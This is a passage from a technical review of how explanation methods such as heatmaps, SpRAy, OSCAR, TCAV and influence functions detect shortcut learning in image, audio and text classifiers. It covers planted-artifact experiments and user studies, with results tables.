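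They tested the finding by filling the strips in other ways, all of which lowered the average "aeroplane" score for pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, a random uniform colour less, and sky blue least, so the network was responding to smooth strips and responded more strongly to blue ones. Adding sky-blue strips to pictures without an aeroplane raised the score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which need strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which need them at the sides.

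The shortcut was minor, since the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues still expect that such a model could raise many false alarms if it monitored the sky through a camera. Searching the original photographs could not have revealed the artifact, because the researchers' own processing had created it.

### Watermarks and mannequins in ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalues of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to this scale by calculating a separability score for each class. The score is high when heatmaps within a cluster are alike and the clusters are far apart, so investigators can begin with the highest-scoring classes.

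To check the score, the researchers judged by eye whether 103 classes contained a suspicious cue. These were the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. The score predicted their judgements well among the top 20, but only about as well as chance in the other two sets. Even some of the bottom 20 classes contained suspicious cues, so a low score does not mean that a class has none.

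The "carton" class had two artifacts, a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and a smaller one in Latin letters at the bottom right. Other clusters contained garbage trucks with a watermark in the corner, mountain bikes inside a grey border, and computer-generated laptop lids shown from the same angle with different patterns. In the "stole" class, a kind of shawl, the heatmaps for one cluster highlighted the heads of the mannequins wearing it.

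Anders and colleagues then added some of these cues to every test picture from 100 classes and measured the accuracy of a standard image network.

| Class the cue came from | Cue | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern of cut pieces | Collapse |
| Carton | Chinese-character watermark | Clear drop |
| Carton | Small Latin-letter watermark | Slight |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the corner | Slight |
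| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Slight |

The small Latin-letter watermark appears in many classes, so it does little to distinguish cartons from other classes, and the cropping used in training may often have removed it. The garbage truck result surprised the researchers because the heatmaps had strongly highlighted that watermark. The heatmaps may have exaggerated its importance, or the network may use it only when a truck is also present. Removing the watermark from the truck pictures would help to test this.

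A mannequin's head varies in position and appearance, so it can't be pasted as neatly into every picture. The researchers instead computed a concept vector for it and added the vector to the network's activations. In one intermediate layer, this lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale where the top class in each picture gets 1. This suggests strong reliance on mannequins, though some of the increase may have come from a legitimate feature, because heatmaps of what the vector represented in this layer covered the stole as well as the head. In a deeper layer, the vector represented almost only the head.

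Position also affects how easily a cue can be found. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it easily groups watermarks that always appear in the same place but can fail to group a cue whose position varies. Anders and colleagues therefore also clustered relevance scores from deeper layers, which depend less on position. For "swimming trunks", the clusters separated best in an intermediate layer. The two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third contained the suspicious cue, bare male torsos. Clustering narrowed the search, but a person still had to decide which clusters represented a shortcut.

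That decision can require expertise. In ISIC 2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs for training diagnostic models, Anders and colleagues identify coloured plasters as an artifact. A plaster is not part of a lesion, but like the mannequin heads, it has no fixed place or shape. In Adience, a set of face photographs, they point to shirt collars, which a model can use to predict a person's sex. Whether a collar is an illegitimate cue depends on whether the model is meant to classify faces or whole pictures of people.

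### Models trained without labels

The horse tag worked as a shortcut because it predicted the label "horse". Unsupervised models, which learn without labels, can also give right answers for the wrong reason. An anomaly detector, for example, learns what normal items look like and flags anything different. If it flags a scratched bolt because of dust beside the scratch, it gets that bolt right but may miss a dust-free bolt with the same scratch.

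Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, developed a way to compute heatmaps for several popular types of anomaly detector and found Clever Hans errors in many forms. They attribute these errors less to the data than to the detectors' structure, which can prevent a detector from picking up the relevant features no matter how many examples it has. Searching the training images for tags and watermarks would not reveal this kind of problem.

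The group later extended the work to representation learning, in which a model learns a general-purpose description of images that other models can use. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, report that the effect is widespread in popular models of both kinds. In medical and industrial-inspection examples, models built on the flawed representations performed significantly worse after plausible changes in the data or in the mix of subgroups. The paper again identifies the models' built-in preferences as a main cause. According to its preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), the heatmaps come from extensions of LRP.

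These findings matter most for foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The research institute BIFOLD points out in its account of the work that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every specialised model built on it, and that common benchmarks don't detect it. A hospital that adapts such a model could therefore inherit a shortcut that is absent from its own data. The hospital could audit its finished model, but it usually couldn't inspect the original developers' training data.

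### Cues that people cannot see

SpRAy depends on a person recognising the cue. This works for watermarks and mannequins, and for the surgical ink marks and chest drains that earlier studies found in medical images. But models can also predict a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally can't identify, so a person looking at the heatmaps might see nothing suspicious.

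*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces this visual judgement with a comparison of three models. Its method, OSCAR, requires the investigator to name a suspected attribute, such as gender in a model that predicts hair colour. The investigator then trains two models to compare with it. The reference model is trained to predict hair colour from data in which hair colour and gender are balanced, and the attribute model is trained to predict gender.

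OSCAR computes a heatmap from each of the three models for every test picture, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. Each region's median rank over all the pictures gives one overall ranking per model. If the audited model uses gender cues, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's ranking. Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because all three models analyse faces, so the method subtracts whatever the reference model can explain. The result is a partial correlation:

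r = (r_AG − r_AR × r_GR) / √((1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_GR²))

Here A is the audited model, G the gender model and R the reference model, and r_AG is the correlation between the rankings of A and G. If A and G correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with R at 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. If A and G correlated at only 0.25, the partial correlation would be zero, because their correlations with R would fully account for the correlation between them.

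Achara and colleagues created a shortcut by choosing which pictures to include, without altering any, so these trials are less natural than the audits of PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. The training set for hair colour had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The partial correlation was about 0.96 for one standard network. It was about 0.9 for a similarly skewed model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute, and 0.89 for one that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

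As the researchers added more blond men and non-blond women, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. The regions that contributed most to it also shifted from the lower face towards the hair. For the X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero, and the contributing regions were spread across much of the image. The researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the cue, but caution that the networks may use something else.

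The study also separates what a model represents from what it uses. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read gender from the hair-colour networks' internal activations. It scored 0.982 for the skewed network and 0.972 for the balanced one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks therefore contained almost the same information about gender, although the balanced one was much more accurate for the group it served worst. An audit that checked only for information about gender would have treated the two networks as equally suspect.

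Matching rankings are indirect evidence, since two models can use different properties of the same region. The method also assumes that each region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in every picture. To estimate how often a correlation would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the regions 10,000 times. Neighbouring regions of a heatmap tend to have similar scores, and shuffling destroys that pattern, so the test probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

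### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a cue that affects only some pictures, just as averaging all the horse heatmaps would have blurred the tag and the hurdles together. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore run the three-model comparison on each picture separately. This gives every picture a shortcut map, showing where the audited model agrees with the attribute model, and a task map, showing where it agrees with the reference model. They then look for recurring patterns in these pairs of maps. Their preferred technique describes each picture as a mixture of eight patterns, so one picture can display several shortcuts.

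The researchers tried this on five image collections, again after skewing the training data. On faces, the task maps concentrated on the hair and the shortcut maps on lower regions. The ISIC 2019 skin-lesion pictures came from two archives with different image sizes, and the researchers made the archive a cue for whether a lesion was malignant. The shortcut maps for these pictures varied widely and often overlapped with the lesion. Differences in colour or resolution between archives would affect the whole picture, so a map of regions may represent them poorly.

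The researchers used half of the test pictures to learn which patterns went with mistakes, then used those patterns to rank the other half by risk of error. In all five collections, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors. An auditor who could check only some of the pictures would therefore find more errors by starting with that fifth than by picking at random.

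It is less clear that the shortcut maps identify what the model relies on. To test this, the researchers covered an eighth of each picture and measured the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Covering the shortcut should narrow the gap. These are the results for one type of network, using the maps for the recurring patterns:

| Collection | Gap before masking (points) | Change: shortcut regions covered | Change: task regions covered | Change: random regions covered |
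|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |

Covering the task regions greatly hurt performance on faces and birds, which supports the task maps there. Covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap only on X-rays, and random masks narrowed it almost as much. The X-ray result was more convincing for a second type of network, where shortcut masks shrank the gap by 7.3 points and random masks widened it by 23.2. A shortcut such as the background of a bird picture may extend well beyond the eighth of the image that was covered, so the network can still use the rest. Achara and colleagues also warn that masks make the pictures unfamiliar to the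 network.

The maps are also ambiguous because a region gets a high shortcut score when the audited model and the attribute model both rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower than expected. A bright area may therefore be one that neither model uses much, so anyone looking for the cue itself would need to separate the two cases.

### What audits leave uncounted

The horse tag, the aeroplane padding and the jigsaw pattern are well supported, because researchers found them in models they had not set out to corrupt and then tested the effect of changing each cue. These cases show that ordinary training on widely used datasets can produce shortcuts, but not how common shortcuts are. The 63 randomly chosen ImageNet classes come closest to a fair sample, and Anders and colleagues found suspicious cues in them only sporadically. That finding is limited to what a few people recognised in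 one network's heatmaps.

Audits probably miss a lot. People overlooked the horse tag for years until heatmaps exposed it, and people inspecting heatmaps overlooked the padding until SpRAy exposed it. SpRAy has trouble with cues that appear in different places and with very small groups of affected pictures, while OSCAR can test only the attributes that somebody thinks to name. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the method may have been unsuited to finding its shortcuts.

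Published results also probably make the methods look more effective than they are, because a watermark that makes a model label a Ferrari as a horse is more likely to be published than a month of unremarkable heatmaps. Researchers also choose which clusters to print. Achara and colleagues illustrate each model with the two patterns, out of eight, whose ten most typical pictures had the highest error rates. This is a reasonable way to show what the method can find, but it gives readers little idea of what a typical pattern looks like.

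Researchers can measure how often a method fails only by testing it on shortcuts they already know about. Anders and colleagues ran a small test like this on ten networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured a fifth of the training examples of a different digit. SpRAy detected most of the colours the networks had learned. But its separability score was close to zero for the network trained with coloured 8s, even though that network often mistook other digits in that colour for 8s.

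## Experiments with planted artifacts: can explanations reveal an unsuspected one?

Researchers who plant an artifact in training data know what an explanation of the resulting model should show, but that knowledge can also spoil the test. Someone who has pasted a hospital tag onto hundreds of X-rays will look for the tag in every heatmap, while an auditor who receives a finished model may not know that tags matter. Experiments differ in how much the people reading the explanations are told about the artifact, and this affects the results.

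### Huskies, wolves and captions

In an early test of this kind, using LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in the snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

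| Students who | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but nearly half the students had already thought of the snow, and both mistakes were clues to it. There was also no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

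Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a user study with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. They trained a second version after removing many of these words from the data. On held-out posts, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%. On web pages about Christianity and atheism, the cleaned version did better, scoring 69.0% to the original's 57.3%. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both classifiers and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. But an auditor usually has only one model and no cleaner version to compare it with.

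Heatmaps did much worse in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced TCAV. The researchers wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions, then tested them on photographs without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have been using the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture. TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

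Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The questions mentioned the caption, so the workers failed at an easier task than finding an unknown cue. No workers rated the networks from TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with those.

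### A tag, a stripe and a blur

One of the cab networks relied on the picture even though every caption in its training data was correct. Planting a cue therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, and researchers have to check that it does before they conclude that an explanation has failed by missing it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included this check in their experiment in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled with one of five age groups, knee X-rays labelled with one of five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they altered the training images of one class ("pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays) by adding a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes or blurring the background.

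To find out whether a model *f* relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the altered class, *j*, and counted how often its answer changed to *j*:

spurious score = P(f(x with cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

For example, if adding the tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. The score is nearly the same measure as a backdoor's attack success rate. Adebayo and colleagues classed a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85, as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, and as neither if it fell in between. The results therefore concern heavy reliance on a cue, and a minor shortcut like the padding around aeroplanes would probably be harder to find.

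The researchers then compared heatmaps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** the flawed model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high score means that the method finds a cue the user knows about.
- **Cause for concern:** the flawed model's heatmap for an image without the cue, compared with the sound model's. A high score means that the heatmap gives an auditor no warning.
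- **False alarm:** the sound model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with the flawed model's. A high score means that a sound model can look flawed.

Each score measures visual similarity, with 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. These are the results for bone age:

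| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

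All four methods highlighted the tag when the flawed model used it, and results were similar for the stripes. None revealed the blur, although the researchers knew exactly where it was.

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound model's heatmaps for tagged hand X-rays with the ideal heatmap for the flawed model and found similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For dog photographs, the sound model's plain gradient matched the flawed model's ideal heatmap more closely (0.76) than the flawed model's own gradient did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues later linked such highlighting to how much a feature stands out.

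The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the heatmaps wouldn't alert an auditor to an unknown tag or stripe. But apart from guided backpropagation, the methods scored between 0.24 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The flawed model's heatmaps therefore differed from the sound model's even on images without the cue. Two sound models might differ just as much, though, and an auditor with only one model has nothing to compare it with. Even if the heatmap of an untagged hand looked odd, it wouldn't show that a hospital tag was the reason.

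### Concept vectors and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, using both the planted cues and the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the concept was the tag or the stripes, the scores distinguished flawed models from sound ones. TCAV didn't detect the blur even when they tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, since it correctly indicated that the sound models didn't rely on the planted cues.

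An auditor who had never thought of tags would have only the scores for the wrist, the finger joints and so on. These scores showed no statistically significant difference between the flawed and sound models, so they would give the auditor no reason to look for another cue.

Some methods, such as ACE, look for concepts automatically. ACE cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts, so it can't test a cue that it never separates from the rest of the image. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

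Influence functions responded to all three cues, including the blur. When a test image contained the cue, the most influential training images were more likely to contain it too if the model was flawed. But the user has to choose a test image with the cue and then notice what the training images have in common. A standard quality check counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's class. Relying on a tag that appears in only one class raises that count, so the check can make the flawed model look better.

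### What 200 users concluded

These comparisons used similarity scores and statistical tests, but auditors have to interpret the explanations themselves. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues and did not warn the other.

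Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, unwarned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

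Only the warned participants with TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. TCAV names each concept it tests, which may make a suspicious cue easier to recognise than when it appears as a bright patch on a heatmap. SmoothGrad had highlighted known tags fairly well by the similarity measure, but warned participants who used it still gave the flawed model a 3.

Unwarned participants didn't conclusively reject the flawed model with any method. The explanations may have had some effect, since all three groups that saw them gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the flawed model also scored a point lower than the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale. Participants who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so some of the effect may have been general wariness.

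Whether someone recommends a model is also an imperfect measure of whether they noticed a cue. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have noticed the cue without considering it serious.

### Information that people cannot see

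Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, accepted that people struggle with unknown cues but argued that the explanations may still contain evidence of them. They also objected to the similarity measures, which they tested on artificial heatmaps for the simple task of telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted cue. An ideal heatmap scored 1 on the known-signal measure, but heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965.

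Adebayo and colleagues had run their own check and found a similarity of less than 0.00023 between two images of random noise. The results may differ so much because the similarity index depends on the assumed range of image values. The bone-age scores may therefore be less inflated than Cardozo and colleagues' example suggests. Still, such scores mean little without a random baseline calculated in the same way.

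Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human reader with a second classifier:

1. For each planted cue, train 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train the second classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
4. Test it on explanations from the other 30 models of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. Random heatmaps scored 0.512 and ideal ones 0.823. The ideal heatmaps didn't reach 1 because some images contained no evidence to distinguish the two kinds of model. For example, when an oval had no stripe and the cue belonged to the hearts, the ideal heatmap marked the oval for both kinds.

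The score's name comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error in bits, ℓ, satisfies

ℓ = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If flawed and sound models produce exactly the same range of explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their explanations never overlap, D is 1 and the classifier can always tell them apart. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

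They then tested real explanations of networks trained on simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image as the cue. These are the classifier's accuracies:

| Images | Planted cue | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
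| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Solid shapes (3dshapes) | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Solid shapes (3dshapes) | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Solid shapes (3dshapes) | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of these accuracies are better than guessing. For the solid shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even with heatmaps of images that had no cue and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. Training on the planted cue had apparently also changed how the networks processed unrelated images.

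The classifier had been trained on 70 models with the same flaw, an advantage that an auditor of a single model would not have, so its success doesn't count as finding an unsuspected cue. A more demanding test would train it on models flawed by a square or a stripe and then check whether it recognised models flawed by noise. The images were also far simpler than X-rays or photographs. Still, the experiment shows that the heatmaps of cue-free images did contain evidence of the flaw, which weakens one explanation for the users' failure.

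### Tracing a prediction back to regions of training images

An auditor can also look for the cue in the training data. In Bacha and George's sheep-and-cow experiment, heatmaps of influential training images revealed the red square, which no heatmap of a test image could show.

Bacha and George use a small linear model to show why this can work. The correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example except one, which is (0, c). They fit the model by ridge regression, which penalises large weights by an amount λ. For a test input (0, t), the prediction is

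f = t × c² / (c² + λ)

With c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 3, the prediction is 2.4. All of it comes from the second feature of that one training example, and the method gives every other feature of every other example a score of exactly zero. Deep networks have no such exact solution, so their training-image heatmaps are approximations.

To check the heatmaps, Bacha and George trained a network on small colour photographs and then gave it one more training step on a partly masked image. They kept either the pixels that the heatmap ranked as most influential or the same number of random pixels, then measured the change in error on the test image. When they kept 20% of the pixels, the influential ones lowered the error by 0.078 on average, while the random ones raised it by 0.083. The difference was still statistically significant when they kept 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%. This is better evidence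 than a plausible-looking heatmap, because the highlighted pixels had a measurable effect on what the network learned.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of dog training pictures that had a coloured patch from 0% to 100%, then pasted the same patch onto test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network more often mistook patched ships for dogs, and the heatmaps of the most harmful training images concentrated more on the patch. But the test images contained the patch, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method works when the patch is absent from them.

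The sheep experiment remains the clearest demonstration of that, but the cue was a bright red square, and the people looking at the heatmaps had put it there. It is unknown whether an auditor who hadn't been warned would notice a fainter cue. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw influential training images gave flawed and sound models the same median rating, but they had no heatmaps showing which parts of those images mattered.

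### Noticing a cue and recognising it as a flaw

Explanations might not be the best way to help people find a cue. Sixt and colleagues compared them with a simple alternative, a grid of 50 images sorted by how confidently the model assigned them to each class. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position, and made the animals' colour and block shape correlate with the class. They could change one attribute at a time, so they knew how much each one mattered. Changing the legs reversed the model's answer in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape.

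*Two4Two* (2021) describes an earlier pilot study with similar animals, in which planted cues were hard to spot. After viewing a simple display of examples, 83% of the 30 participants recognised that the model used the position of the limbs, but only 43% noticed a planted colour cue and 47% a planted rotation cue.

In Sixt and colleagues' main study, 240 people saw either the sorted grid, automatically discovered concepts or counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the model's answer, and then judged which attributes were relevant to the model. Participants did better with the grid than with the concepts. They did about as well with counterfactuals as with the grid overall, and identified some attributes more accurately. Sixt and colleagues didn't test heatmaps, which would have had trouble separating colour from block shape because the two occupy the same pixels. The participants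 had a list of attributes to consider, which an auditor looking for an unsuspected cue wouldn't have.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used huskies and wolves again, but asked participants to study a few of the model's predictions and then predict its answers for new images. Grad-CAM, occlusion maps and SmoothGrad all improved participants' predictions over the baseline. But none of the heatmap methods helped on ImageNet photographs, where the aim was to understand the model's failures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the design and its 1,150 participants, reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the model's answers. An auditor may therefore do worse with a poor heatmap than with no heatmap.

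People can also see a cue without regarding it as a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Each verdict was explained with five other pictures that the AI supposedly considered similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was presumably using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

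Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three features are relevant to danger, so it makes sense to prefer an AI that keeps them the same. Ratings should have been higher when the background varied, but they were slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while 14 had the opposite preference. When the AI failed to keep the distance the same, participants gave it more credit for keeping the background the same, roughly as a model that had learned a background shortcut would.

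Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features in the pictures mattered to safety rather than whether the AI was right to use them. The participants were novices, and railway or machine-learning experts might do better. But the repeated background was easy to see, whereas a real model might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery, which would look different in every picture.

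In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), most of the senior radiologists surveyed mentioned possible bias in the data or training, but only half of them agreed that explanations could reveal it. The survey recorded opinions and did not test how well radiologists find such biases.

Even a carefully designed user study can reveal to participants what it is testing. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark the concepts that a model should not use. The instructions first explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow, so the participants resembled the warned group in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Such a study can measure how well people distinguish suspicious concepts from legitimate ones, but not whether they would look for suspicious concepts unprompted.

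### Generating a list of suspects

People do better when they have a specific cue to consider, so newer methods try to supply candidate cues. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the parts of each recording that explain a classifier's decision. Several audio-language models describe these parts in words, and a language model lists the concepts that recur in the descriptions. A person then has to review only this list. When the researchers controlled whether the data contained a spurious correlation, the method reliably revealed shortcuts, such as using laughter to recognise applause. The reviewer must still decide whether laughter is a legitimate cue, and the method can name only sounds that the audio-language models can describe.

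Audio classifiers can learn planted cues as readily as image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs only to recordings of happy speech. The classifier's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor who saw only the scores would think the model with the shortcut was much better.

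For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a statistical way to shorten the list. It looks at training examples where a cue is present but the label it usually goes with, *k*, is wrong, and measures how often the model still predicts *k*:

r = P(model predicts k | cue present, true label is not k)

It then tests whether this rate is higher than the rate when the cue is absent. The same calculation would work for the watermarked dogs and cats. Suppose a model mistakes 60 of the 200 watermarked cats for dogs (30%), but only 40 of the 800 cats without a watermark (5%). A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, so the watermark would remain a candidate for more demanding tests with altered inputs.

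This screening needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree. There would be none to count for a cue like the hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, because the tag appeared only on pre-puberty X-rays.

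## Experiments on whether heatmaps reflect what a model learned

In the hospital-tag experiments, heatmaps highlighted the tag even in models that did not use it. Clark and colleagues measured how much this highlighting depends on what a model has learned. They gave the same watermark a different role in each of three training sets, then compared the trained networks' heatmaps on the same images.

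### One watermark, three training sets

The pictures showed 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with a line of text near the top. In the class-linked set, it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each, and in the third set, it appeared on none. For each set, the researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks, one for each combination of five random data splits and five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

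| Training set | Class-linked test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their performance fell sharply once the watermark stopped predicting the class. Those in the middle row did about equally well on all three kinds of data. A heatmap method that reflects what a network has learned should therefore distinguish the two groups.

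To find out, the researchers made heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They ignored the signs of the scores and calculated

ratio = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

They tested integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two methods new to this discussion. Deconvolution is a relative of guided backpropagation. Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, which average an input's effect on the output over the possible combinations of other inputs. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for an edge-detection filter and for the raw pixel values, neither of which involves a network. These are the average ratios for dog pictures with the watermark:

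| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP, small constant added (ε rule) | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP, positive contributions favoured (αβ rule) | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

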